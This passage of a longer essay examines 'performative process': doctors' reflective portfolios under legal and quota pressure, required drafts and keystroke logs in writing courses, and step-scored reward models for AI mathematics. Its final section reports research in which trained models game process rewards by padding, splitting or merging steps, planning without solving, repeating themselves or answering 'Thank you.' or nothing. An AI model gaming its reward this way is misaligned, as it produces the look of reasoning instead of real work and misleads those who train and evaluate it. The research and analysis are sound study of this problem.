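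The government accepted all the recommendations, according to NHS England's *Williams Review into Gross Negligence Manslaughter in Healthcare* (2019), but new legislation has been slow. In June 2026 the GMC (2026) was still awaiting a revised draft of the order that will govern it, which it expected to go before the UK's legislatures that autumn. The review had also recommended ending the GMC's right to appeal against tribunal decisions, which it used against Bawa-Garba, because doctors' mistrust of the GMC was discouraging them from reflecting. In March 2026 the government proposed to keep that right, according to a statement on Parallel Parliament (2026).

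The GMC's *Disclosure of reflective notes* says that a court may request doctors' reflections and that notes should focus on the learning, without a full discussion of the case. Leaving out detail may protect doctors, but it makes the notes harder to assess. If an entry says only "I will chase blood results sooner", a trainer cannot tell whether that was the right lesson. The facts should be in the patient's records, but the trainer would have to look for them. Zoe Norris, a GP who appraises other doctors, told Pulse that it was unrealistic to expect doctors to leave out factual detail.

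Gorton and Goessler report that some medical colleges in Australia and New Zealand have obtained legal protection for the reflective parts of their training programmes, which makes it a criminal offence to disclose identifying information outside the programme. Comparing portfolios from protected and unprotected colleges could show whether the protection makes trainees more candid about their mistakes.

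### Writing for credit

Teachers knew that assessed reflections could be insincere long before doctors began to fear the courts. Emery and her co-authors cite Hargreaves's *So how do you feel about that?* (2004) and Hobbs's *Faking it or hating it* (2007) as evidence that people who want to do well academically may invent events or write what they think a supervisor wants to read.

de la Croix and Veen (2018), in *The reflective zombie*, turn this into a thought experiment. Two medical students hand in identical reflective reports, receive the same A−, and score the same on a questionnaire about reflection. One has reflected and the other has only pretended to, and nothing in the grader's hands can tell them apart. The pretender is the reflective zombie. The example assumes a perfect imitation, which must be rare, but students can come fairly close if they know the phrases that graders look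 for. A checklist can also penalise real reflection. A student who thinks hard about a consultation and decides that she handled it well may lose marks because the scheme expects her to change something.

De la Croix and Veen believe that a teacher could usually identify the zombie after a ten-minute conversation. They offer no test of this, though the Oxford board's interviews with design candidates relied on a similar idea.

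Quotas can produce insincere entries even when nobody grades the prose. Participants in the 2024 study described requirements ranging from one reflection a fortnight to three or four a week. Some trainees wrote entries only to meet the quota, or tailored them to parts of the curriculum they had not yet covered. One said he would not otherwise have reflected on those events in that way but needed "to tick a box".

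A long record can mislead for the same reason. One of the Scottish GPs filled in reflective templates for every part of the appraisal, far more than anyone else in the sample. When asked, the doctor was not sure they helped, except in presenting the material to the appraiser "in a form that seems acceptable".

### Learning from compulsory reflection

These entries may still do some good. De la Croix and Veen concede that going through the motions can be a way to learn, and they count this as an argument for keeping reflection compulsory. They describe a colleague who felt like a fraud when she began to practise, did what she thought people expected of a doctor, and gradually gained insight and confidence. *The reliability characteristics of the REFLECT rubric for assessing reflective capacity*, a study of a scoring guide for reflective writing, notes that an assessor may miss reflection that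 results from the writing. For example, a student might start an entry for the marks and notice halfway through that she had ignored a patient's question.

The international graduates in the 2024 study had to write reflections, and many said they learned from them. They most often valued the chance to assess their own work. One interviewee was confident that they would not repeat the mistakes described in the entries. Among the hospital trainees who wrote reflections, only 25% agreed that doing so had improved their practice, and 42% disagreed. These findings are self-reported, and neither study compared doctors who had to write with similar doctors who did not. *Is reflection like soap?* (Schaepkens, Veen and de la Croix, 2021) examined 47 reviews of research on reflection in medical education and found no definite evidence on how to foster it.

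If compulsory writing does teach, a trainee who writes a dull reflection to fill a quota might learn a little from it. But a trainee who avoids writing about her own mistake misses the exercise that the South Yorkshire trainees found most valuable, unless she works through the mistake privately or with someone she trusts.

### Fear and quotas in one portfolio

Trainees who fear punishment may leave mistakes out of their portfolios, so a portfolio without mistakes is poor evidence that they made none. Similar omissions may occur when training penalises what a model writes in its reasoning trace. Trainees also add material to get credit. When they write to fill a quota, an entry about a difficult consultation is poor evidence that the consultation was difficult or that they thought much about it.

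The same trainee can face both pressures. Someone who owes three entries this week but is afraid to write about a prescribing error still has to write about something, and a teaching session or a colleague's error is safer. The portfolio may be as long as it would have been without the fear, so counting entries would not show what the trainee left out.

The two problems also need different remedies. A lower quota would reduce the number of forced entries but would not make it safer to admit a mistake. Legal protection might encourage admissions, but trainees would still have to find something to say every week. Wakeling and colleagues suggest that doctors discuss their work with a facilitator and that the portfolio record only the topics covered, which could help with both problems. Many of the Scottish doctors already preferred talking to writing, and one said that the appraiser had "teased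 out more reflection" than the portfolio contained.

Anyone who later read the portfolio would then have to rely on the facilitator's judgement. The doctor would also have to trust the facilitator, because O'Riordan's account of a conversation, not the e-portfolio, became evidence in Bawa-Garba's trial.

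## Required drafts and version histories in writing courses

Writing teachers began collecting drafts so they could help with an essay while the student could still change it. Tobin (2001) recalls in *Process Pedagogy* that students in the college writing course he took in 1971 wrote a dozen papers, usually starting after midnight the night before the deadline. The teacher corrected the papers in detail, but students could rewrite only one each quarter, so they had little chance to use his advice on the others.

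In the same year, Janet Emig published a study of how school pupils write. According to *Janet Emig's "Composing Aloud" Method* (2023), she met eight Chicago pupils in their last year of high school four times each and recorded them thinking aloud as they wrote. They planned and revised less when a teacher had assigned the writing than when they had chosen to write. Eight pupils are too few to establish a general rule, but most had been picked by their heads of English and all were of average ability or better, so weak writing skills are unlikely to explain the difference.

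Donald Murray, a journalist who became a professor at the University of New Hampshire, urged teachers to work on unfinished writing. In 1978 his colleague Donald Graves proposed that teachers hold short, frequent conferences with students as they wrote and guide them through several drafts. *Joining the Writing Research Conversation, 1977–1987*, a chapter on Murray's career, describes how Murray helped Graves when Graves could not start the report that made this proposal. Murray gave him a cardboard box, taped shut with a slit in the top. Graves put each day's writing into it, Murray read the pages that night and commented on them in time for the next day's work, and Graves was soon writing again.

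Graves wrote those pages knowing that someone would collect them, but they were not performative process, because the report needed them and nobody was grading them. When Tobin took up Murray's methods, he likewise told his students that he would respond to their first drafts without grading them. He admits the drafts were not especially good, but he thought the class had more energy, and he found himself reading for what an essay might become instead of for errors.

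In a 1995 Education Week commentary, Millie Davis of the National Council of Teachers of English said that process writing had "swept the nation" within five years. By 1998, 80% of students in a national test sample said they regularly did process-writing activities, according to ASCD's *Is Process Writing the Write Stuff*. Students who planned before writing scored higher on average. But stronger students may plan more, so the scores do not show that requiring a plan improves an essay.

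### Drafts in the portfolio

Once schools assessed portfolios of writing, drafts could affect the result. *Teachers' and Students' Roles in Large-Scale Portfolio Assessment* (Gearhart and Wolf, 1995) examines a Californian programme that asked pupils to show "a range of processes from planning to revising, editing and presenting". Teachers at 15 schools tried it from January 1994, and raters scored portfolios from grades 4 and 8 that May. A few months later, the governor vetoed the bill to continue the state's whole assessment system.

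Pupils chose the evidence with their teachers' help, because the programme was also meant to teach them to judge their own writing. This makes a good portfolio harder to interpret. The pupil may have revised thoughtfully, or her teacher may have known which papers would convince a rater that she had. Gearhart and Wolf also describe some pupils who offered little analysis of their revisions, some who gave generic or vague accounts, and others who explained what they had changed. A vague account might come from a pupil who barely revised or from one who revised well but couldn't describe it.

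The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Portfolios in English 100*, a guide for instructors of a first-year course, suggests a more useful kind of draft, in which students include earlier versions with the instructor's written comments and classmates' feedback. An instructor who commented on a draft in week five knows it existed then, and can see whether the student used the comments in the next version. The guide says that including drafts can discourage plagiarism, but calls this an additional benefit. Its main reasons concern learning, such as giving students room to take risks before anyone judges the finished work.

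### What students handed in as a first draft

Students have much less reason to write a draft that receives no comments. For *Mind the Gap*, an article in an undergraduate research journal, Kiama (2026) interviewed four university students about first drafts they had written in high school, and asked specifically about drafts that had received no feedback from teachers. All four had attended the same small private school in Virginia, and each interview lasted about half an hour.

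Eleanor, as Kiama calls her, quickly wrote and submitted an outline if the teacher allowed bullet points. If the teacher wanted full sentences, she wrote the whole paper, submitted it as a draft and later corrected the grammar. Caleb usually handed in an outline, but often took the final paper in a completely different direction. Roselyn said that teachers wanted students to "prove that they've been thinking about the paper". She generally wrote something separate from her real essay to "appease the teacher", but sometimes wrote the full essay early and called it a draft.

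Roselyn's separate piece is a very clear case of performative process, since by her own account the essay didn't need it. Eleanor's early essay is different because she wrote it herself and it became the final version, so the record is misleading only if the teacher takes it for a rough attempt that she then rethought. The three students who wrote full papers as drafts corrected sentences afterwards, but none described changing the argument or the organisation.

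The evidence comes from four former pupils of one school, recruited through a class group chat, so it cannot show how common this is. Kiama also disliked first drafts at school, and her classmates may have felt free to complain to her. But they did not have much to gain by admitting how little effort they had put into the assignments.

Teachers had also told the students little about what a draft was for, and scholars disagree about this. Kiama contrasts Peter Elbow, who sees a first draft as the fragmented result of writing without stopping to correct anything, with writers who treat it as a nearly finished paper. A teacher who expects every honest essay to begin as the mess Elbow describes will therefore distrust honest students who follow the other definition and write first drafts that need only proofreading.

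### From learning to authorship

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a student who wanted to avoid writing an essay could copy published text, which a teacher might find by searching for matching sentences, or have someone else write the essay. A chatbot like ChatGPT can write a new essay in seconds, so there may be no original to find. Teachers who could no longer judge authorship from the finished essay had a stronger reason to look at how it was written, and what the Wisconsin guide called an additional benefit of drafts became a main purpose of requiring them.

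Word processors already kept a suitable record. An online editor such as Google Docs saves changes as the writer makes them and groups them into dated versions under the name of the account. A teacher with access can compare Tuesday evening's version with Wednesday's and see which paragraphs are new. If 900 words appear between two versions a minute apart, the student almost certainly pasted them in, but she may have copied them from her own notes or from another file where she had written the essay offline.

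A keystroke log is more detailed, recording the time of each key press along with deletions, pastes and cursor movements. A replay tool uses this log, or the editor's saved changes, to play back the writing at high speed. With these tools a teacher can see sentences that the student wrote and removed, which three submitted drafts would not contain.

This kind of record shows when characters entered a document through a particular account. It doesn't identify who typed them or show where the ideas came from, although some companies sell it as proof of authorship. A student might type every word of an essay whose argument came from a chatbot, and whether that counts as cheating depends on the course's rules. Students can also fake drafts and typing records, so neither should settle a case alone.

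### How composing differs from copying

A student copying a finished text looks back at the source every few words, so her pauses tend to be short and can fall in the middle of a phrase. Pauses are often longer when she is composing, especially before a new sentence or paragraph, because she has to decide what comes next. She may also reread what she has written and find that an earlier sentence no longer fits.

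Emig's recordings show how irregular composing can be. Her pupils broke off to criticise what they had written, express feelings or digress. Lynn, the pupil she described most fully, moved back and forth between planning, forming and changing a sentence. A log can record some of this movement as numbers, but honest writers can depart from any of the usual patterns.

| What the log records | More typical of composing | More typical of copying | An honest exception |
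|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Longer before sentences and paragraphs | Shorter and more evenly spread | A writer who planned the sentences on a walk |
| Deletions | Whole phrases and sentences | Mistyped letters and words | A careful writer who settles on the wording before typing |
| Movement | Returns to earlier passages | Steady progress from beginning to end | A student typing up her handwritten draft |

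One measure divides the number of words in the final essay by the number the student typed while writing it. Suppose two students hand in essays of 1,200 words. One typed 2,000 words and deleted 800, so 60% of her typing remained. The other typed 1,260 words, and 95% remained. The second record looks more like copying, but it would also fit a student who had worked from a detailed outline. Researchers can train a program on essays of known origin to combine this figure with pauses and movement.

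Pauses are hard to interpret. Emig noted that a silence might be filled with writing or reading, and that even a seemingly empty one could hold important thinking. A log would show the same 40-second gap whether a student was working out an objection, answering a text message or reading a chatbot's reply in another window.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

To test such a program, researchers need logs from people who composed and from people who copied. The easiest way to get them is to ask some volunteers to write an essay and others to retype an existing text. These copyists have no reason to disguise their copying, so a program could separate the two groups almost perfectly and still do much worse with students who would fail a course if caught. In a more demanding test, researchers would reward copyists for passing as authors and include honest writers who type up handwritten drafts.

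When most students are honest, even a fairly accurate program for detecting copied essays can flag many innocent students. Suppose 1,000 students submit essays and 50 of them copied. The program identifies 90% of the copied essays and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It flags 45 copyists and 19 honest writers, so about 30% of the flagged students did nothing wrong. If the copyists learn to avoid detection and the program catches only 40% of them, it flags 20 copyists and the same 19 honest writers, so about half of the flagged students did nothing wrong.

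A teacher who compared drafts with finished work might have suspected some of Kiama's students of cheating. Caleb's final paper often had nothing in common with his outline, as a teacher might expect if he had submitted someone else's work. Eleanor wrote her complete essay in one sitting and barely changed it. Detailed logs might have shown that she composed it, but a coarse version history might not have.

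A version history in which an outline appears late, or never, is weak evidence against a student, because there is no normal order of work that a teacher can rely on. In *Functions of Outlining among College Students in Four Disciplines*, 65% of the students outlined at some point. They outlined at various stages, combined outlining with other methods, and used outlines for different purposes depending on the assignment and the teacher's guidance.

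### Writing with a reader watching

Kiama's account of her own schooldays illustrates how close observation might affect an honest student. She loved writing, but she typed her first thoughts into an unintelligible document that she wanted nobody to see. Having to submit a first draft felt to her like having a microscope held to her brain. She recalls that, for only a completion grade, she had to choose between rushing out an entire paper in two days to call it a draft and creating an artificial record of a process to meet the teacher's expectations.

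Jonah, another of her interviewees, took drafts less seriously but was still nervous because teachers would read them. He submitted one when he was sure it "didn't sound stupid". He and Kiama could both choose which version to submit. Students whose documents are tracked lose that choice, because the history records everything they type, including sentences they delete seconds later.

Requiring version histories could discourage the kind of writing early process teachers valued. Elbow advised writers to put down everything that might belong in a piece without worrying about how it sounded, and to tolerate visible mistakes. A student who thinks a teacher may replay those mistakes could start writing more cautiously. Or she could keep the messy draft private by writing it in a notebook and typing up a clean copy, but then her version history would look like that of a student who had copied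 the text.

Emig's method had a milder form of the same difficulty, since her pupils weren't facing an accusation of cheating. As the 2023 article notes, students who compose aloud on a researcher's instructions are unlikely to voice every thought, and the practice is somewhat artificial. To learn how tracking affects students, a university could run otherwise identical classes with and without it, then ask students in both where they did their first thinking and how often a teacher had doubted their work. Asking only students the software had flagged would miss those who quietly moved their drafting elsewhere.

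### Marks for the process

There is a good case for giving drafts some credit. A grade that ignores them can favor a student who could already write well over one who improved a great deal during the course. Intermediate deadlines also spread out the work, so students have time to use advice. Wisconsin's instructors give no letter grades on individual assignments and assess both the finished papers and the student's development, so an early attempt can fail without hurting the student much.

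Deadlines do not always have this effect. Eleanor thought first drafts were probably good because they pushed her to start, but she admitted that she rarely started earlier than she otherwise would have. Roselyn would write a draft at the last minute, hand it in, and then leave the essay alone until the night before the final deadline.

Credit for visible revision can have the same effect as the design folder's compulsory page of alternatives. A student who thinks for three days and writes one strong version has a reason to put mistakes into an early draft so she can correct them. Giving full credit for handing in any draft removes that reason, but it may also lead students to hand in work like Roselyn's, which served no purpose beyond the credit.

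Requiring drafts is more promising when students get feedback they want in return, as Graves did when he received Murray's comments the next morning. As with McLaren's feedback portfolios in Scotland, a student who hides the real work misses out on help with it. The mark can then depend mostly on the final essay. Kiama chose drafts without feedback for her interviews, so they are better evidence against collecting drafts without responding to them than against requiring drafts in general.

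A teacher who spends ten minutes on each draft needs 50 hours for 100 students writing three drafts each. Marking a draft as complete takes seconds, which appeals to a teacher with several classes even if she knows that students learn less from it.

### Questions about the drafts

A teacher who doubts a record can ask the student about it. The teacher might point to a paragraph that disappeared between two versions and ask why the student cut it, or ask what would happen to the argument if a particular source were wrong. This kind of conversation resembles Murray's weekly conferences, in which a student told him what she had accomplished in her last draft and what she intended in the next.

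Questions about a student's drafts test whether the student understands the essay and can give reasons for its changes, but they test authorship only indirectly. Someone who didn't write the essay may have studied it carefully, and the author may have forgotten why she moved a paragraph. These questions are still harder to prepare for than a request to summarise the essay, because there are more possible questions and the reasons for changes often don't appear in the final text.

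A fluent answer may also be one the student has only just thought of. Virginia Mixon Swindell, a writing-centre consultant and one of the contributors to the 2023 article on Emig, asks students what a sentence means or how a paragraph connects to their thesis. She finds that they often begin composing as they reply, without realising it. This is excellent for the essay, but it means that a student can give a sensible reason for a change she made on impulse, and neither she nor the teacher may notice that the reason is new.

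A student's honest explanation of a draft can sound bad. If a teacher asked Roselyn why her draft had so little to do with her essay, the honest answer would be that she wrote the draft to get the assignment out of the way. She would be admitting to performative process, but she would still have written the essay herself. If the teacher treats performative process and submitting someone else's work as the same offence, Roselyn has a reason to claim falsely that she changed her mind after the draft.

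The direct evidence for these conversations is limited, since neither the Oxford board's interviews nor de la Croix and Veen's ten-minute conversation comes with a controlled test. Suppose 80% of a class wrote their own essays, and 85% of those students answer the questions well, as do 30% of the rest. A good answer raises the probability that a student wrote the essay from 80% to about 92%. A poor answer lowers it only to about 46%, so nearly half of the students who answer poorly would have written their essays. A teacher could reasonably look further after a poor answer, but it would be a bad basis for a penalty.

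Interviews also take a lot of time. If a teacher spends five minutes rereading the drafts and ten minutes talking to each of 120 students, one assignment takes 30 hours. Choosing one student in five at random would reduce this to six hours, and students who did not know whether they would be chosen would still have some reason to understand their own work. Interviewing only students whom software has flagged takes even less time, but then being invited implies being suspected, and a frightened student is likely to explain herself badly.

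Some students would be at a disadvantage even in a friendly conversation. A student who stammers, is hard of hearing or is working in a second language may understand her essay well but answer slowly, and an examiner could mistake the delay for ignorance. Teachers can reduce this disadvantage by letting students look at their drafts during the conversation, giving them time to think, and allowing them to write their answers in the room if they need to. Other students may do better in conversation than on paper. Dalel Serda, who also contributed to the 2023 article, describes Scott, a community-college student who called himself a bad reader and writer. When the class discussion turned to sport, he stood up and explained how practising for fights resembled practising writing, then developed the idea in his written response that week.

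## Step-by-step scoring of AI mathematical solutions

The process seems easier to grade in mathematics than in essay writing. A line of a solution is usually either valid or not, most problems have one right answer, and a program can read thousands of solutions in the time a teacher needs to question one student about her drafts. Researchers have therefore built process reward models, which score every step of a solution, and have used the scores to train other models. This training changed the steps the models wrote, but often in ways that had little to do with mathematics.

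### How a step gets its score

To build a process reward model, researchers have a language model write many solutions in separate steps, then label each step. Human labels are expensive, and PRM800K, the most widely used collection, needed 800,000 of them to cover about 12,000 problems, according to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). Math-Shepherd, a later dataset, replaced human annotators with a model that continues the solution several times from each step. The step's label depends on how often those continuations reach the correct answer (*LeanPRM*, 2026).

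The grader then learns to predict the labels. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, and replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a score. They used the human labels in PRM800K to train only the new layer at first, and then the whole network.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish labels for a step's local correctness from labels for its value, meaning its expected contribution to the final answer. A line that repeats the question is correct but contributes nothing, and value labels don't necessarily penalize it. If a solution has a 90% chance of success before the line, it still has a 90% chance after it, so the line gets a high score. Only the change in value from one step to the next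 would show that the line added nothing.

### Early results

In an early comparison by Uesato and colleagues, models trained on steps reached correct answers through faulty reasoning less often than models trained on final answers alone. The researchers still considered training on outcomes the cheaper way to get correct answers when a program or a user can quickly check them. They recommended process feedback mainly where no reliable and complete check exists or where the reasoning itself matters, as in education.

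Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected the PRM800K labels and used them to train a verifier, a model that estimates which of several solutions is correct. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over a verifier trained on final answers at about 8%. That figure measures success at solving problems, so it is not comparable with Uesato and colleagues' error rates, which measure how often solutions with correct final answers contain reasoning errors.

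Verifiers of this kind work well for choosing among finished solutions. Cheng and colleagues applied their grader to 1,024 attempts per problem by an older 7-billion-parameter model. On the competition problems in MATH, a single attempt was right 42.4% of the time, the most common answer 57.4%, and the answer chosen using the grader 62.6%. The grader had never scored the model that wrote these solutions, so the model had no chance to adapt to the grader, whereas reinforcement learning gives a model thousands of chances to do so.

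### Turning many scores into one reward

A solution with several steps has several scores, and the developer has to decide how to combine them. Suppose a grader gives every step 0.9. One model solves a problem in three steps, and another solves it in ten, seven of which are unnecessary.

| Way of combining the scores | Three steps at 0.9 | Ten steps at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 9.0 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.9 |
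| Lowest score | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.73 | 0.35 |

When the step scores are summed, the padded solution earns more than three times as much. Sums are the usual choice in reinforcement learning, which credits each action with the rewards that follow it. Summing makes sense in a game where every point counts, but a proof doesn't get better with each additional correct line.

If a solution contains a mistake, a model can raise its average step score by splitting the sound steps into smaller ones. A solution with three sound steps out of four scores 0.75. Splitting each sound step into three makes nine steps out of ten sound and raises the score to 0.9, although the mistake is still there.

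Taking the lowest score removes both incentives, since additional good steps can't raise it. Researchers often use this rule to select among finished solutions. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) instead multiplies the scores, treating each as the probability that the step contains no error. This is much harsher on long solutions, including those of a careful writer who shows every line. Both rules are also weak against nearly empty responses, which give the grader very little to mark down.

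### Planning without solving

Cheng and colleagues compared the sum of the step scores with the lowest step score, using the same grader for both. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems from MATH, with eight attempts at each problem, and tested it on five sets of competition questions.

In one nine-step attempt, the first three steps discussed how to approach the problem, and the other six tried to solve it, with some errors. Each step's credit was its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The three planning steps received 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. The fourth step scored about 0.90 on its own, but the errors after it reduced its credit to −0.17. All six solution steps had negative credit, so training made them less likely, including the parts that were right, and made the planning more likely.

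Soon the model was only planning. When asked for the value of a trigonometric expression, it wrote seven numbered steps with headings. The last step was to combine the results into a final value, but the model never calculated one. A teacher would notice if a student similarly handed in a detailed outline instead of an essay.

Both training runs that used the sum collapsed at step 25, even though one of them also rewarded correct final answers on a tenth of the problems. By step 80 the average test score was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

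The repair was to give most of the weight to the worst step. In the version Cheng and colleagues used, the weight falls off smoothly:

weighted score of a step = score × (*e*^(−score ÷ *T*) ÷ the sum of *e*^(−score ÷ *T*) over all steps)

The smaller *T* is, the more the weakest step determines the credit. As *T* approaches zero, the worst step and every step before it receive the lowest score as their credit, and the steps after it receive none. When Cheng and colleagues applied a mild form of this to the nine-step attempt, all nine steps received negative credit, and the first wrong step received the most. Training with weakest-step credit stayed stable for over 200 training steps, and the model matched the accuracy of one trained on final answers in about 30% as many training steps.

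The final scores were less impressive than the speed. Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3% for the model trained only on step scores and 48.3% for the one trained on final answers, but the five results they list for the step-score model also average 48.3%. They took each result from the best version saved during training, so the figures don't show whether anything went wrong later.

### One step, then none

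At step 270 of the run that used only step scores, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on the process reward model alone. Their grader scores each step using only the question and the steps before it. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error as an opening line, and the grader cannot detect that it is the entire answer.

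Under a different setting, the model had written solutions with a single step. Training compares each attempt with the others in its group, and one way to do this is to subtract the group's average step score from every step, which favours attempts with fewer steps. If two attempts both total 0.9 and the average is 0.1, an attempt with one step scores 0.8 after the subtraction, while an attempt with five steps scores 0.4. The program recognised steps by the blank lines between them, so the model stopped leaving blank lines and wrote its whole solution as one step. Cheng and colleagues solved this by spreading the comparison over the maximum response length, so that the number of steps no longer mattered.

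They countered the empty answers by supplying correct final answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems, and otherwise relied on the step scores. Combined with weakest-step credit, this kept training about as stable as training on final answers alone, and the average score rose to 53.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from one small set of questions, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four sets barely changed. The evidence that checked answers prevent collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make the model better at mathematics.

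The step scores were not a complete defence, either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled their weight in a run with a related model, training collapsed at step 365. Long, extremely repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer had begun to appear four training steps earlier, and the answer check rewarded them. The researchers tried giving no reward to solutions that a program identified as repetitive, but the model then repeated itself in near-synonyms, which the program missed.

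### Splitting steps and merging them

Rahman and colleagues used a newer kind of grader, which writes an explanation before it judges each step and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. To make the training labels, they had one model check every solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. They also labelled 788 steps themselves, without seeing the model's labels. The majority votes matched their own labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

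They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several reward formulas, one of which included the average:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps ÷ all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

The verdict is 1 if the grader accepts the solution and 0 if it doesn't. If a solution has three good steps out of four and the grader still accepts it, the reward is 0.90. Splitting the good steps into smaller ones raises the reward to 0.96. The difference is small, but training divides it by the spread of rewards within the group of attempts at the same problem. If the grader accepts all 16 attempts, the verdicts cancel out and training favours the attempts with the highest share of correct steps.

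The number of steps in the model's solutions rose steadily during training. One problem asked for all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. At training step 80, the model solved it in 19 steps. At training step 270, it needed 39, and it used separate steps among the first nine to say that it must understand the notation, that 17 is a number in the given base, and that 97 is another. Both solutions reached the correct total of 70, but the longer one included 14 in a list of divisors greater than 16 and ruled it out two steps later. This formula gave the worst test results of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

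Another formula, taken from earlier work, had the opposite effect. It gave each correct step a reward of 1 divided by the number of steps, and credited each word with the total reward for its own step and all later steps. In a correct five-step solution, words in the first step receive 1 and words in the last step receive 0.2. If the whole solution is a single step, every word receives 1. The model responded by putting its entire solution inside one pair of step markers. The grader still tried to divide the text into steps, but it typically marked the first part correct, and the solution still counted as one step in the formula.

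Rahman and colleagues also tried a formula that ignored the average and used the step judgments as a filter. Correct steps in successful solutions gained credit, wrong steps in failed solutions lost it, and credit for the rest did not change. Solutions grew longer even faster than before, and as they did, the grader found fewer of their mistakes, so there was little left to filter.

To address all of these problems, Rahman and colleagues added a penalty related to the number of steps. With the filter, their best reported average over three test sets was 44.0%, compared with 38% for training on known answers. They don't give a formula for the penalty or report how much it contributed. A penalty on length needs careful tuning, because a hard problem may really take 39 steps.

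Their simplest successful formula based the reward only on the grader's final verdict, although the grader also examined each step and explained its judgment. The model trained this way averaged 47.4% on six test sets, compared with 43.9% for the model trained on known answers. Some of these sets have only about 30 questions, so a few lucky answers can affect the scores, but the advantage was similar when the researchers averaged 16 attempts at every question.

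Even this reward needed formatting rules. In an early version, the model failed a problem about a walk to a coffee shop, then added an unrelated matrix multiplication and got that right, and the grader gave the response full marks. Within 50 to 100 training steps, rewards from the step-judging graders reached their maximum, and test accuracy fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring a single marked answer with nothing after it. The same failure eventually occurred with a grader that judged only outcomes, so step scoring wasn't the cause.

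### Repetition and the chance of success

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, found a cruder form of padding. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 57,000 problems, using graders built from the Math-Shepherd labels. One was a standard process reward model, and another had learned to rank neighbouring steps. With both, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. Responses became very long and scored close to 1 on a 0-to-1 measure of repeated word sequences.

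Models also write unnecessary reasoning when no step score rewards it, so length alone doesn't prove that a reward caused the padding. But Zhang and colleagues saw the reward and the repetition rise together as the answers got worse, which is hard to explain if the scores didn't contribute to the repetition.

Their repair changes what a score means. The grader estimates *h*, the chance that a step makes a correct answer unreachable, assuming that nothing had gone wrong before it. The step's reward is the logarithm of 1 − *h*. A completely safe step earns 0, and a risky one earns a negative amount. Adding these rewards gives the logarithm of the estimated chance that the whole solution is right:

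total reward = log(1 − *h*₁) + log(1 − *h*₂) + … = log(estimated chance of a correct answer)

Suppose each of three steps has a 10% risk. The estimated chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, and the total reward is −0.32. If the model splits one step into several smaller ones with the same combined risk, the total stays the same. Adding up the scores is harmless here because they measure changes in the chance of success, so a line that adds no risk, such as a repeated one, earns nothing.

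This method avoided the collapse. Without any known answers in the reward, the model scored 77.8% on a 500-question sample of MATH, compared with 71.6% for the standard process reward model and 76.2% for training on known answers alone. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), it scored 43.3%, compared with 10.0% and 30.0% for the other two. But when Zhang and colleagues added known answers to their method, the AIME score dropped to 33.3%. The AIME has only 30 questions, so that drop is a difference of three questions, and the larger gaps also call for some caution.

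The formula might still allow blank answers. A correct solution could follow "Thank you.", so a grader that reads from left to right could reasonably give that answer a reward of 0, the highest available. Zhang and colleagues report no collapse into such answers and describe their method as robust. They also note that the model used more phrases such as "let's check" as its accuracy rose. They take this as a sign of self-reflection, but counting phrases can't show whether the checks changed the answers.

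### Process rewards in 2026

Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models often beat outcome graders at choosing among solutions or guiding a search, if good step labels exist. In reinforcement learning, they find the advantage less clear and reward hacking sometimes severe. Cheng and colleagues point out that DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts in developing R1. *VeriGate* (2026) also calls naive reliance on them as the main reward "problematic", because they are trained on imperfect labels and the model being trained can exploit their errors.

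Recent work has therefore tried to base the scores on checks that are harder to game. *LeanPRM* gets its step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically, and uses them to train a grader that reads proofs in ordinary language. This should make the labels more accurate, but the grader is still a learned model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned grader with an automatic check. Each operation in a program declares the types of its input and output, and a computer checks whether the step matches the declaration. Persuasive wording can't get a step past this check, but a pointless step of the right type would pass.

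*PRO-Step* (2026) applies step scores outside mathematics, to systems that look up documents before answering a question. Its grader scores each step on whether it is logical and whether the retrieved passages support it. The scores guide a search through possible steps, which produces pairs of better and worse examples for training.

Process scores may now be more useful in some of these areas than in mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to check recent systems' solutions to MATH problems and found that correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare. Such answers were common when models had to choose the better of two responses and explain why, since a model with only two options can easily be right for a bad reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique alongside a correct choice 26% of the time, and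 Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 34% of the time.

Wang and colleagues reward a critique for resembling what a human reviewer wrote, but only if the model also chose the right response. A wrong choice earns 0, a right choice earns 1, and a right choice with a good critique earns up to 2. This prevents a model from earning reward through its explanations alone, as the planner in Cheng's experiment did. A score based only on how many of the reviewer's points the critique covered tended to cause reward hacking, presumably because a long list of complaints covers more points. They chose a measure that also counts how many of the model's own points were relevant.

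### The formula or the grader

Some of these failures would have happened even if the grader had judged every step correctly. If every correct step adds to the total, adding unnecessary correct steps raises the reward. If the reward depends on the share of correct steps, splitting correct steps raises it, and if the reward shrinks as steps are added, merging steps raises it. The best evidence is in Rahman and colleagues' experiments, where the same grader led to more and more steps under one formula and to a single step under another. For a similar reason, the examiners who wanted a page for every stage of the design process received those pages.

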